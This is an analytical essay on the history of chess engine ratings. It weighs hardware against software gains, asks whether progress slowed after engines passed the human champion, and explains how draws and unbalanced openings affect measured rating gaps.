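Ratings stayed close to a straight line for decades, which is puzzling because their growth should have slowed. Computer speed has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, but engines generally gain less from each doubling as they get faster.

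Houdini 3 shows how much rating growth would have slowed with one unchanging engine. Suppose programmers had stopped work on chess and run Houdini 3 on each year's new computers, starting at 4,000 positions per move. If speed grows by 38% a year, it doubles every 2.15 years, so the rating gain per year is 0.465 times the gain per doubling.

| Years from the start | Positions per move | Gain per doubling | Gain per year |
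|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 303 | 141 |
| 8.6 | 64,000 | 179 | 83 |
| 15.1 | 512,000 | 134 | 62 |
| 21.5 | 4.1 million | 79 | 37 |
| 25.8 | 16.4 million | 68 | 32 |

In a little over 21 years, the yearly gain falls by about three quarters, from 141 points to 37. Self-play probably exaggerates all of these gains, but reducing them by the same proportion would not change the shape of the curve. A chart of the frozen engine's rating would bend noticeably within ten years.

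A chart of the top-rated engines over time follows many engines, each with its own curve of rating against computing speed. Programmers usually designed each engine for roughly the speeds at which it competed. When a new engine takes the lead, the record moves to a higher curve. That curve may also be steeper at the same speed, so the new engine gains more from the next doubling of speed than the old one would have.

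Some evidence suggests that, at high speeds, newer engines gain more rating points from each doubling of speed than older ones do. Rebel gained 36 to 49 points per doubling between 90,000 and 17.5 million positions per move. Over most of that range, Houdini gained an average of about 100 points per doubling in self-play, or perhaps 60 after a correction for self-play. Stockfish 8 averaged only 46, but it played few games at its highest speeds, and those results probably understate its gains.

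A constant yearly gain from software would not have kept ratings rising linearly while the gain from hardware shrank. If software had added 20 points a year while the gain from hardware fell from 141 points to 37, as it does for Houdini, the total gain would have dropped from 161 points a year to 57. For the rise to stay linear, either software had to add more as hardware added less, or new engines had to restore part of the rating gain from extra speed.

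The gain from each doubling of speed probably fell less over the years than tests of a single engine suggest, and better software probably made up for the decline. Belle gained roughly 90 to 100 points per doubling in the early 1980s. Later engines running at much higher speeds, including Houdini at the fastest speed tested and Stockfish on eight processor threads, still gained about 60 to 70. This decline is far smaller than Houdini's fall from 303 points per doubling to 68. At 0.46 doublings a year, a drop from 100 points per doubling to 60 reduces hardware's contribution from 46 points a year to 28. Software would have had to add about 18 more points a year to make up for it.

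Ratings rose in a straight line because programmers found improvements at about the rate needed to offset the shrinking gains from speed. There is no mathematical reason the two changes had to cancel.

### Software made for bigger computers

Some of those improvements, probably including late move reductions, were useful mainly because computers had become faster. The reductions grow with the remaining depth, so they save much more work in a deep search than in a shallow one. A programmer in 1980 might have gained little from them.

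In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments to separate the gains of hardware from those of software. He wanted to know how quickly software improves with research, as a guide to the future of AI, and chess had an unusually long and consistent record. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers.

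To separate these, he proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one:

- The old engine runs on the hardware of its own time. The tester reduces the new engine's computing power to find the least with which it can still win.
- The new engine runs on modern hardware. The tester raises the old engine's computing power until it can compete.

In Christiano's invented example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. The first match measures how much the software improved at the task programmers built the old engine to do. It may understate what was possible, because few people kept working on engines for slow computers. The second match also includes the benefit of adapting the software to modern speeds. Typical measures of software progress fall between the two.

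Hippke's pair of Stockfish versions is a small test of the idea. Stockfish 13 needed 375,000 positions per move to match Stockfish 3 at 10 million, a factor of 27. In the other direction, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. The factors are close enough to suggest little adaptation in the eight years between the versions, but the first comes from only ten games.

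The level of play chosen as the target makes more difference over a longer period. Christiano later used Hippke's curves to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the world computer champion of 1995. He found that Stockfish's algorithms could have won that championship at about a fiftieth of the computing cost, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for matching the 1995 champion, but software mattered much more for matching the best engine of 2015, because old programs could not practically reach that level on any computer.

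Combining Hippke's results also gives a rough table of four ratings. The modern ratings are for his stated speed of 17.5 million positions per move, and the rating for Stockfish 8 on an old PC is Kasparov's peak.

| | PC of the mid-1990s | Modern processor |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2850 | 3302 |

The gain from the top left to the bottom right is 887 points. Hardware adds 274 of them (31%) if it changes first and 452 (51%) if it changes after the software. Software adds the rest, which is 613 points in the first case and 435 in the second. Both calculations use the same four ratings, and neither order is more correct than the other.

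The same faster hardware added 452 points to Stockfish but only 274 to Rebel. The 178-point difference, which required both the new computer and an engine that could use it, is Christiano's third cause of progress. Thompson and colleagues' definition seems to count these points with hardware, since it includes "algorithm changes needed to harness it". That would make hardware's share 51%.

The four ratings come from different lists and machines, so the figures are only illustrative. Lowering Rebel's starting rating to 2315 to match SSDF's later scale would reduce the 178 points to 78.

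Faster computers also help engines indirectly. Programmers use them to compute perfect play for endgames with few pieces and to tune engines over huge numbers of games. Complete tables for endgames with up to seven pieces take about 140 terabytes, and Hippke estimates that they add perhaps 50 rating points. Christiano wanted to leave out any such knowledge that would have required too much computing power in the old engine's time, since counting it as a software gain would exaggerate what human research had achieved.

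### How much effort the software gains took

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined how the effort put into Stockfish affected its progress between 2013 and 2024. They first converted rating gains into speed. If a new version is ΔE points stronger on equal hardware, they count its software as more efficient by a factor of

exp(ΔE / 143).

A gain of 143 rating points is equivalent to making the computer e (about 2.7) times as fast, and a gain of 99 points is equivalent to doubling its speed. With this conversion, software progress can be measured in the same unit as hardware progress.

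A single constant can only be approximate, because a doubling of speed doesn't add the same number of points at every level of play. The formula converts the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in self-play into an 82-fold speedup, and CCRL's 379 points into a 14-fold one. Hippke's direct measurement, 32-fold, lies between the two. The conversion gives the right order of magnitude, but the result depends heavily on the choice of ratings.

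As a measure of effort, Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. They related effort to progress with an equation that economists use for research:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the software's efficiency, I is the number of tests per day, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. A positive β means improvements become harder to find as the engine gets better, and λ measures how much a higher rate of testing speeds up progress.

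The estimates are 0.476 for β and 0.392 for λ. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. For efficiency A to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, the number of tests per day must grow in proportion to A^(β/λ), so each doubling of efficiency requires about 2.3 times as many tests.

If software efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year, the conversion formula translates that growth into a constant number of rating points per year. Software progress in this model therefore resembles hardware progress, because both require exponential growth in the input to produce steady gains in rating.

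A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the number of tests, gives a much higher estimate of returns. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the other estimate. It works well only under conditions that Stockfish's history doesn't meet, such as steady exponential growth in both quantities. Progress included a large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural evaluation, so Erdil and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps.

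The evidence that testing effort affects progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but not overwhelming. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than a model that ignored effort. Progress could also affect effort, if people run more tests when the engine seems to be improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this but did not find one.

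The number of tests also depends partly on hardware. Faster computers can play more test games in a day, which lets developers detect smaller improvements and try more ideas. Erdil and colleagues identify this as a general problem for studies of software progress, since growth in the computing power used for experiments can be mistaken for a gain from research alone. Some of the 77% that Hippke attributes to software since Rebel would not have been possible on 1990s computers.

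## Testing for a break at the level of the human champion

Software gains could at any time have stopped making up for the shrinking gains from speed. The level of the human champion is an obvious place to look for a break in the trend, because once programs passed it, there were no stronger human opponents left to beat and developers had much less publicity to gain. The test requires a date when programs passed the champion, and there are good arguments for two dates, nine years apart.

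### When programs reached champion level

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 on special-purpose hardware that nobody could buy. As AI Impacts points out, winning one match doesn't establish that the machine was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts dates computers passing the level of the human champion to 2006, when Rybka 1.2, the top program on SSDF's list, reached 2902, above the peak ratings of both Kasparov (2851) and Carlsen (2882).

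The top program on the SSDF list was rated 2808 at the end of 2005. If the top rating rose evenly during 2006, it passed Kasparov's peak rating in the middle of the year and Carlsen's in October. The straight line fitted to the ratings of all SSDF's year-end leaders passes the two peaks in February and September 2006.

Mismatch between SSDF's scale and the human one is a larger source of error than the choice of champion. If SSDF had not cut its ratings by 100 points in August 2000, its top-rated computer would have been at 2859 at the end of 2002, and the date when computers pass the human champion would fall about four years earlier.

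Matches against the best players give some support to both dates. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and Deep Junior drew 3–3 with Kasparov early in 2003. According to ChessBase, SSDF's top program was rated only 2755 at that time, but the programs in these matches ran on faster computers than SSDF's. In late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, which corresponds to a rating lead of 120 points. So 2006 is a reasonable date for a program on an ordinary PC to reach the human champion's level. This date could be off by several years, and is more likely too late than too early.

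### How far Deep Blue stood above the PC line

Kasparov was rated about 2800 at the time of the 1997 match, so Deep Blue's 58-point lead over him implies a rating of about 2860. The line through SSDF's leaders stood at about 2410 in May 1997, roughly 450 points lower. That gap equals nine years of progress at 50 points a year, and SSDF's leader did reach 2860 about nine years later, in mid-2006.

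Six games are too few to measure the lead precisely. A margin of 200 points either way puts it between 250 and 650 points, or five to thirteen years. Separately, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, reportedly won over 90% of his test games against the PC program Fritz before the match, which implies a lead of at least 380 points.

The lead is also plausible given the hardware. The Deep Blue team planned for a gain of 60 points per doubling of speed. At that rate, a 450-point lead requires seven and a half doublings, or about 180 times the speed.

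Deep Blue was much less exceptional compared with other expensive machines. The best programs on any computer had reached about 2000 by 1980, and a rise of 39 points a year from there gives about 2680 in 1997. Deep Blue's estimated rating is 180 points higher, which is within the margin of error for the match.

### What could have caused a break

Programmers might have depended on help from strong human players. Grandmasters helped build opening libraries, and games against strong humans exposed weaknesses that games between similar programs could miss. If this help was essential, progress should have slowed once programs became stronger than the players who helped improve them, regardless of the hardware. For programs on home computers, the slowdown should have begun around 2006.

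Funding could also have fallen after a machine beat the champion. In that case the change should begin in 1997 and affect expensive machines more than home computers.

Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess computers peaked in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, which is evidence that money left computer chess. That cost depends on how much computing power a system uses and on the price of that power. They estimate that the computing power a given sum could buy for chess grew by about 48% a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to deliver more computing for the same money. Spending rises when chess programs increase their computing power faster than that, as they did in the years before the Kasparov matches. Thompson and colleagues attribute the later fall to a desire for lower-cost systems.

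A loss of funding might reduce the yearly gain only briefly. Moving from a supercomputer to a PC lowers a program's rating by a fixed number of points, but PCs get faster each year at the usual rate, so the rating can then climb at its old pace. A record of the best machine ever built would show a plateau until PC programs caught up. Deep Blue never played again after the match, and the best PC programs took about nine years to reach its level.

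If progress came only from searching the tree of moves, there should be no break at either date. Searching one ply deeper takes the same kind of work for a program rated 2900 as for one rated 2800, and the search doesn't depend on how well humans play. The gain from each doubling of speed shrinks as engines get faster, but this would bend the line gradually. Engines can also play one another, as they have for SSDF's list since 1984.

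### The slopes before and after

SSDF's table of year-end leaders can be used to test for a break with engine opponents throughout. The engines always ran on the kind of hardware that hobbyists owned, so Deep Blue and its budget don't affect the series. The table below gives the slope of a separate least-squares line for each period. The 95% margins assume that errors in different years are independent.

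| Period | Year-end ratings | Points a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | 12 | 54 | ±9 |
| 1997–2007 | 11 | 50 | ±9 |
| 2008–2023 | 16 | 30 | ±5 |

The slope fell only slightly after Deep Blue's victory, and the decline disappears if the low first rating of 1984 is left out, which makes the earlier slope 49. The 303-point jump of 2008 falls between the second and third periods, so it doesn't affect any of the three slopes.

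SSDF cut its ratings by 100 points in 2000, which could have produced a false break here. In the ratings as first published, the first three of the second period are 100 points too high. Using them would give a slope of 39 points a year from 1997 to 2007 instead of 50, and progress would seem to have slowed just after Kasparov lost.

Separate lines are easy to compare, but the usual test fits the whole record at once, with a line that can bend at a chosen date T:

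R = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T).

Here t is the year, and max(0, t − T) is zero until T and the number of years since T afterwards. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. If c is clearly different from zero, the slope has changed. To allow for a jump, the tester adds a term that is zero before the jump and a constant afterwards, which lets the second line start at a different height.

A fitted line that bends at the end of 2006, with no allowance for a jump, has a slope of 57 points a year before the bend and 41 after. Separate lines fitted before and after 2008 have slopes of 53 and 30, and the second line starts about 130 points above the first. The apparent slowdown therefore depends partly on how the test handles the 2008 jump. Only the 2007 year-end rating falls between the crossing and the jump, so no regression on these data can cleanly separate a break at champion level from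 the events of 2008.

### How small a change the data can detect

Even without the jump, some forty annual ratings can reveal only a fairly large change of slope. If n yearly ratings miss their line by a typical error of s points, the standard error of the slope is

s × √(12 / (n × (n² − 1))).

With twenty ratings on each side of a break and a typical error of 40 points, each slope has a standard error of about 1.6 points a year. The errors of the two slopes combine, so a difference of about 4 points a year would be significant at the 95% level.

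This is too optimistic, because ratings in neighbouring years are not independent. If half of each year's error carries over to the next, the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.7, and the difference needed rises to 7 points. The real change would have to be about 10 points a year, a fifth of the usual pace, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The test for a break in 1997 is weaker still, with only 12 ratings before it and 11 in the period after. The difference between 54 and 50 points a year has a margin of error of about 11 points, or nearly 20 if half of each error carries over to the next. The test could therefore have missed a moderate slowdown or speedup after Deep Blue. The fall to 30 points a year after 2008 is too large to attribute to this kind of error.

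### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses a different test, designed to detect sudden advances. It measures how many years early each advance came, and classes 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and at least 100 years as a large one.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. The researcher divides the new gain by the average rate of progress up to the previous data point, then subtracts the years that passed between the two points. In its example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

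The top rating on the SSDF list rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, an average of 56.7 points a year. At that rate, the 303-point gain in 2008 equals 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 years more than the one year that passed. AI Impacts therefore reports a discontinuity of four years in 2008 and none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The next largest jump, in 1999, comes to 1.3 years by the same calculation.

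The series does not include Deep Blue. If SSDF had been able to test it in May 1997 and it had scored 2860, it would have counted as a discontinuity of about eight and a half years, which is below the ten-year threshold. But the margin of error for the Kasparov match extends well past that threshold.

This method can detect jumps but not slowdowns. If the top rating had stopped rising in 2006, the method would have found no discontinuity. It also compares each point only with the trend before it, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

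### Taking the 2008 jump apart

ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* reports that Deep Rybka 3 led SSDF's list of 26 September 2008 with a rating of 3238. Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top at the same time as SSDF moved from its 1.2 GHz machine to the faster quad-core computer.

Grace separated the effects of the new computer and Rybka 3 by looking at other programs and other lists. The 120-point rise in SSDF's average rating presumably came from the new computer. CCRL and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT) kept their hardware unchanged, and their top ratings also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, but by roughly 120 points less than SSDF's. By this estimate, the new computer accounts for about 120 of the 303 points and Rybka 3 for about 180.

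Later SSDF lists allow a rough check on both parts. Shredder 8 was rated 2800 on the old machine at the end of 2004, and *The SSDF Rating List 2019-07-08* (2019) rates it 2889 on the quad-core. The gain of 89 points is somewhat below the average of 120, but it may slightly understate the effect of the hardware change. Rybka 2.3.1, still on the old machine, had fallen from 2935 to 2922 by February 2019, and a similar decline would have lowered Shredder's later rating.

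*The SSDF Rating List 2019-02-28* (2019) puts the newer programs Shredder 12 and Fritz 13 only 62 and 68 points above Rybka 2.3.1 on the old machine. Rybka 3's much larger gain therefore seems to have been specific to that program, and its competitors did not match it for some time. Taken alone, a gain of 180 points in one year is a discontinuity of a little over two years.

### The flat years and what followed

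After the jump, SSDF's top rating barely changed, going from 3238 at the end of 2008 to 3241 at the end of 2013. In 2013, Grace described decades of steady progress, a large jump in 2008 and no progress since. If the record had ended there, it would have supported the idea that programs stall soon after passing the best humans.

The flat years were also evidence against a popular claim that open-source engines had brought a burst of progress by letting programmers share ideas. Houdini's author, Robert Houdart, credited much of its strength to two open-source engines, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. Grace took such testimony seriously but found no general improvement in the ratings that open source could explain.

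The stall is probably smaller than it appears in SSDF's table. Grace described Houdini as the top-rated program of 2013, but no version of it appears among SSDF's year-end leaders. SSDF also used the same quad-core computer for its leaders from 2008 to 2016, so faster hardware added nothing to their ratings in those years.

Progress then resumed, with the top rating rising from 3241 at the end of 2013 to 3573 at the end of 2020, or 47 points a year. This was close to the usual pace, so if open source did cause a burst after 2013, it only returned progress to that pace.

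The table below compares the ratings with a line fitted only to the years 1985 to 2007 and then extended. That line rises 52 points a year.

| End of | Top SSDF rating | Extended line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2935 | 2962 | −27 |
| 2008 | 3238 | 3014 | +224 |
| 2010 | 3227 | 3118 | +109 |
| 2013 | 3241 | 3274 | −33 |
| 2017 | 3406 | 3482 | −76 |
| 2020 | 3573 | 3638 | −65 |
| 2023 | 3586 | 3794 | −208 |

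The jump did not last. By 2013 the rating was slightly below the old trend line. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2013, the top rating rose 306 points, or 51 a year, which is the usual pace. Rybka 3 and the new computer seem to have brought several years of progress forward, and the rating then stayed flat while the trend line caught up.

This explains much of the low slope of 30 points a year after 2008. A line that starts at the end of 2008 begins at the top of the jump, so it includes the flat years but not the gain before them. Starting one year earlier and stopping at the end of 2020 gives an average of 49 points a year. The rest of the slowdown comes from the last three years, when the top rating rose by only 13 points. By then the top programs were about 700 points above the human champion, so passing his level is very unlikely to have caused it.

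The 65-point shortfall in 2020 is also within the uncertainty of the extended line. The slope of 52 points a year has a margin of about 4 points a year when we allow for errors that carry over from year to year, and this amounts to roughly 90 points by 2020. The 208-point shortfall in 2023 is outside the margin, though SSDF tested few new computers in those years and draws between top engines may compress the rating differences.

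Comparing leaders on the same computer removes the effect of hardware upgrades:

- On the 1.2 GHz machine, the top rating rose by 226 points between the end of 2001 and the end of 2007, or 38 a year.
- On the quad-core, it rose by 128 points between 2008 and 2016, or 16 a year.
- On the eight-core machine that followed, it rose by 172 points between 2017 and 2021, or 43 a year.

Software progress was therefore slow for a while after programs passed the human champion, and then at least as fast as before. The slow period began with an unusually strong program, which made the later gains look small. If progress had continued to depend on human teachers, we would not expect it to recover. By 2017 programmers had gone more than ten years without human opponents who could challenge their best engines.

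The top rating had also stalled just below champion level, rising only from 2791 at the end of 2003 to 2808 at the end of 2005. Rybka 1.2 then added 94 points in a single year on the same computer. Before that gain, an observer might have concluded that programs were approaching a barrier near the strength of the best humans.

### The change of opponents in 2006

Thompson and colleagues compiled a long record that also covers the point when programs passed the human champion, but it switches from human to engine opponents in 2006. They switched because programs had become too strong for humans, so the change was bound to coincide with the level at which a break might occur.

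A real slowdown could therefore stay hidden. Suppose progress fell from 40 points a year to 27 after 2006, but games between engines exaggerated rating differences by a factor of 1.5, which is one forum contributor's rough estimate for high ratings. Measured progress would still be about 40 points a year. If games between engines instead understated the differences, the ratings would show a slowdown that hadn't happened.

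The scatter is also too large for a useful test. Programs' ratings typically differ by 180 points from the line relating rating to speed. If they scatter as widely around the trend over time, a slope fitted to ten programs spread evenly from 2006 to 2019 would have a margin of error of about 27 points a year. Even a halving of the pace, from 37.6 points a year to 19, could not be reliably detected.

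SSDF used engine opponents both before and after the crossing, so its list avoids the sudden change. The list could still exaggerate rating differences more at some playing strengths than at others. The same contributor said that engine lists exaggerate differences only above 2600, a level that SSDF's leaders passed in 2000. If so, part of their later progress came from the scale, and a constant measured slope would hide some slowing.

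### The pace within the human range

The time programs took to pass through the human range gives a simple check on the slope. AI Impacts counts 49 years from beginner level (the 1957 program, rated about 800) to superhuman level (Rybka 1.2, rated 2902). That is a gain of about 2,100 points, or about 43 a year. If the first program was instead rated 1200, the average is about 35 a year.

From the end of 2006 to July 2020, the top SSDF rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 49 points a year. By this measure, progress was slightly faster above the human range than within it. The early ratings are too uncertain to establish that progress sped up, and the two parts of the record come from different sources, but the record shows no sign of a barrier at champion level.

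SSDF's own scale gives a cleaner figure for how fast programs crossed the upper part of the human range. The top program on the SSDF list passed 2200, the usual level of a master, in 1993, FIDE's grandmaster threshold of 2500 in 1999, and Kasparov's peak rating in 2006. Going from master to champion took about 13 years, at 50 points a year.

Using Deep Blue as the crossing changes the result. The best machine gained about 51 points a year from 1957 to 1997, rising from 800 to 2860, and then 30 a year until 2020, when it reached 3558. Part of this apparent break may come from basing Deep Blue's rating on a six-game match. Lowering that rating by 200 points changes the two slopes to 46 and 39 points a year. The rest of the break reflects the move from a supercomputer to home computers, since SSDF's leaders took nine years to match Deep Blue's rating while improving at their usual pace.

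## How far the line can be extended

SSDF's record ends in 2023, with its top rating 208 points below the old trend line. Extending the line further requires other lists, which no longer give even a single engine the same rating. Ratings for Stockfish 18, released in early 2026, range from 3612 to 4093. The lowest is from *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), the Chess Engine Grand Tournament's list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives two ratings from games with shuffled starting positions. *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026) uses openings that favour White.

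| List | Date | Starting positions | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT 40/20 | February 2026 | ordinary chess | 3612 |
| CCRL Chess324 | September 2026 | a small set of shuffled back rows | 3829 |
| Pohl | November 2026 | unbalanced openings | 3875 |
| CCRL FRC | September 2026 | Fischer random, with shuffled back rows | 4093 |

Stockfish also has close rivals. It ranked fourth on CEGT's list in February, and Schüle's March update gave another engine, Reckless 0.9.0, the same rating and rank. Reckless leads CCRL's Fischer random list with 4101. Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processor cores, led CCRL's fast list for ordinary chess in May 2026 with 3792 (CCRL, 2026).

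The current release is Stockfish 19, from September 2026. Stockfish's developers claim a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. They claimed up to 46 points each for versions 17 and 18, measured against the version before. The three claimed gains total up to 136 points in a little over three years, or 43 a year. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 19 is only 94 points above Stockfish 16, or 30 a year.

SSDF's top rating rose by only about 4 points a year in its last three years. CCRL's main list, which uses a time control of 40 moves in 15 minutes, shows the long-term trend better. In a December 2024 thread, Banks put Stockfish 17, running on one processor, 950 points above Spike 1.1, an engine from 2006. Rybka was about 200 points stronger than Spike in 2006, so the best engine's rating has risen by roughly 42 points a year since then. Corbit guessed in the same thread that the next 50 points would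 take two years, a little over half that pace.

The fitted SSDF line, extended to the end of 2026, reaches 3901. Pohl chose the 3905 rating for Stockfish 19 himself, so its closeness to the line is a coincidence.

### The neural network of 2020

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules that programmers wrote and tuned by hand. Version 12 introduced NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" first developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. The developers kept the old rules for some positions until version 16.1.

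The network's inputs are facts about the position, such as "the white king is on g1 and there is a black knight on f4". With 64 squares for the king and ten other kinds of piece that can each be on 64 squares, there are 40,960 possible facts for each player's king. At most 30 are true at once, because the board holds at most 30 pieces besides the kings. In the original Stockfish network, each fact has a stored list of 256 numbers. The engine adds up the lists for all the true facts, once from each player's point of view, and passes the two totals through three small layers of calculation to get a single evaluation.

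The network runs fast because a move changes very little. Adding up 30 lists of 256 numbers takes 7,680 additions for each player. An ordinary move makes one fact false and another true, so the engine can subtract one list and add another, which takes 512 operations. A king move changes all the facts for that player, so the engine has to recalculate that total. The remaining layers need about 17,000 multiplications, but these use small whole numbers, and an ordinary processor can handle many of them at once. Stockfish can therefore still run on ordinary processors, whereas Lc0's much larger network normally runs on a graphics card.

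Training sets the stored numbers. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, which they scored with a strong Lc0 network.

Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that version 12 was 130 points stronger than version 11, and that Chess.com's own tests had confirmed the gain. Stockfish 11 had gained 50 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 12 also won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost, where a game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.

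The 130-point gain equals about two and a half years of progress at 50 points a year. It is less than half the 2008 jump on SSDF's list, and self-play may have exaggerated the gain. If the factor of 1.7 between self-play and CCRL's ratings applies here, it would be about 76 points.

The effect on SSDF's list was smaller still. The top rating rose from 3558 in July 2020, before the release, to 3573 at the end of the year, when Stockfish 12 led. That rise understates how much the network improved Stockfish, because it compares the list's leaders at two dates rather than two versions of Stockfish. Another engine, Booot, gained 42 points on the same list when its author replaced its evaluation with a neural network, but the gain was within the margin of error after only 185 games.

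NNUE did not change the long-term trend on SSDF's list. At the end of 2020, the top rating was about as far below the extended 1985–2007 line as it had been three years earlier. The network probably helped ratings keep rising at their usual pace for a few years, as earlier advances in search had done.

### Why draws compress ratings

If two engines draw 98% of their games and the stronger one wins the rest, it scores 51%, with 49% from draws and 2% from wins. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of only 7 points, however much better it analyses.

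More generally, if a share d of the games are draws, the stronger engine can score at most 1 − d/2. The largest possible rating lead is then

400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d).

| Share of draws | Highest possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 93% | 53.5% | 24 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

The best engines are already close to these limits. On CCRL's fast list, Stockfish 17.1 drew 74.8% of its 3,086 games and scored 62.2%. It therefore lost only about a dozen games (0.4%). Drawing those games instead would add only 1 or 2 points to its rating, so it must turn draws into wins to gain much more against the same opponents.

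Draws also shrink smaller rating gaps. For two closely matched engines, the overall gap is roughly the gap calculated from their decisive games alone, multiplied by the share of games that are decisive. If 93% of games are drawn, a 100-point gap in the decisive games becomes about 7 points overall.

In a larger example from *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), Stockfish played 27,000 fast games against other engines. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 rating points. Without the draws, its score was 87%, which corresponds to a lead of 327 points.

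Some testers prefer to leave out draws for this reason. In the thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, which includes a list by Schröder, Kaufman called such ratings "WILO", for wins and losses. He argued that they keep rating gaps from shrinking at longer time limits. But they fail when one side hardly ever loses, because the odds become enormous and depend on a few games.

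Draws also reduce random error. In a 1,000-game match with 98% draws and a score of 51%, the margin of error is about 3 rating points, so the winner's 7-point lead is still statistically significant. In an even match with 50% draws, the margin would be about 15 points. Testers can still tell which engine is better, but the size of the rating gap no longer shows how much better it plays.

### Draw rates and unbalanced openings

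Draws have become more common among top engines. In *CCRL draw percentage?*, clumma counted 49% draws in the CCRL games of Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, and 57% in those of Stockfish 6, from early 2015. On CCRL's fast list in 2026, Reckless drew 89.9% of its games, even though each side had only two minutes plus one second a move. The rate over the whole list is 45.9% because weaker engines draw much less often.

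SCCT (2025), a site that runs engine tournaments, reported 93% draws in a competition between top engines at a longer time limit of 15 minutes plus three seconds a move. Stockfish won with a score of about 55%. It drew 91% of its games and must have won nearly all the others, yet its rating was only 9 points above that of another engine, Reckless.

Testers reduce the number of draws by starting from positions where White has a large advantage, close to the line between a draw and a win. Each engine plays both sides of every opening, so neither benefits overall. The stronger engine can win with White and hold a draw with Black. If it did both every time, it would score 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. From balanced openings, the same two engines might draw nearly every game.

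Pohl's openings have this effect. In 27,000 games between versions of Stockfish and its close relatives, at 30 minutes plus five seconds a move, White won 36.4%, Black won 0.1% and 63.4% were draws. *Season 26 league 1 statistics* (2024) gives a similar draw rate, 64.4%, for a league of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The organisers chose the openings for that league, and a game typically lasted an hour. Neither figure shows that top engines have become less likely to draw from ordinary positions.

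The measured gap then depends on the openings. The table below shows Stockfish 18's lead over five other engines on CEGT's list (including one rating from Schüle's April update) and on CCRL's Chess324 list.

| Opponent | Stockfish 18's lead, CEGT | Stockfish 18's lead, Chess324 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 0 | 7 |
| Obsidian 16 | 17 | 63 |
| Alexandria 9.0 | 24 | 63 |
| Caissa 1.25 | 40 | 80 |
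| Quanticade 3.0 | 42 | 109 |

Stockfish's average lead is 25 points on CEGT's list and 64 on Chess324, about two and a half times as large. The openings may not explain the whole difference, because the CEGT leads have margins of error of about 15 points and the two groups also use different time limits and opponents. But both groups tested the same engine versions, and Stockfish's lead is larger on Chess324 in every row.

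Anyone who claims that engines gain "30 points a year" therefore needs to specify the openings used. The choice of openings also makes it hard to compare recent releases of Stockfish with old ones. Stockfish 6 and 7 gained 50 and 60 points over their predecessors in self-play, not far above the 44 to 46 of the latest versions. However, Pohl notes that Fishtest, the developers' testing network, used his unbalanced openings for a time. If the recent gains come from such openings and the older ones from balanced openings, progress may have slowed despite the similar numbers.

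### Whether faster computers still help

Blass claimed, without giving data, that doubling a top engine's speed now adds almost nothing to its rating. Draws limit this gain. If two copies of an engine draw 93% of their games, the faster one can gain at most 24 points, even if it wins all the others. A gain near zero would therefore be unsurprising in long games from balanced openings, where draws are common, whether or not the extra time improved the moves.

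CCRL's fast list allows a rough check, since it rates Stockfish 17.1 on eight processor cores 26 points above Reckless 0.9.0 on one. On CEGT's list, Reckless and Stockfish 18 have the same rating on one processor, and Pohl found Stockfish 18 to be 18 points stronger than Stockfish 17.1. Using eight cores instead of one therefore seems to have added 26 to 44 points, or about 9 to 15 for each doubling of cores.

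This estimate combines different engines and lists, and the 26-point lead alone has a margin of error of about 16 points. Eight cores are also less than eight times as useful as one. Still, the gain is far below the about 60 points per doubling that Stockfish got from eight threads before it adopted NNUE, though that figure came from self-play.

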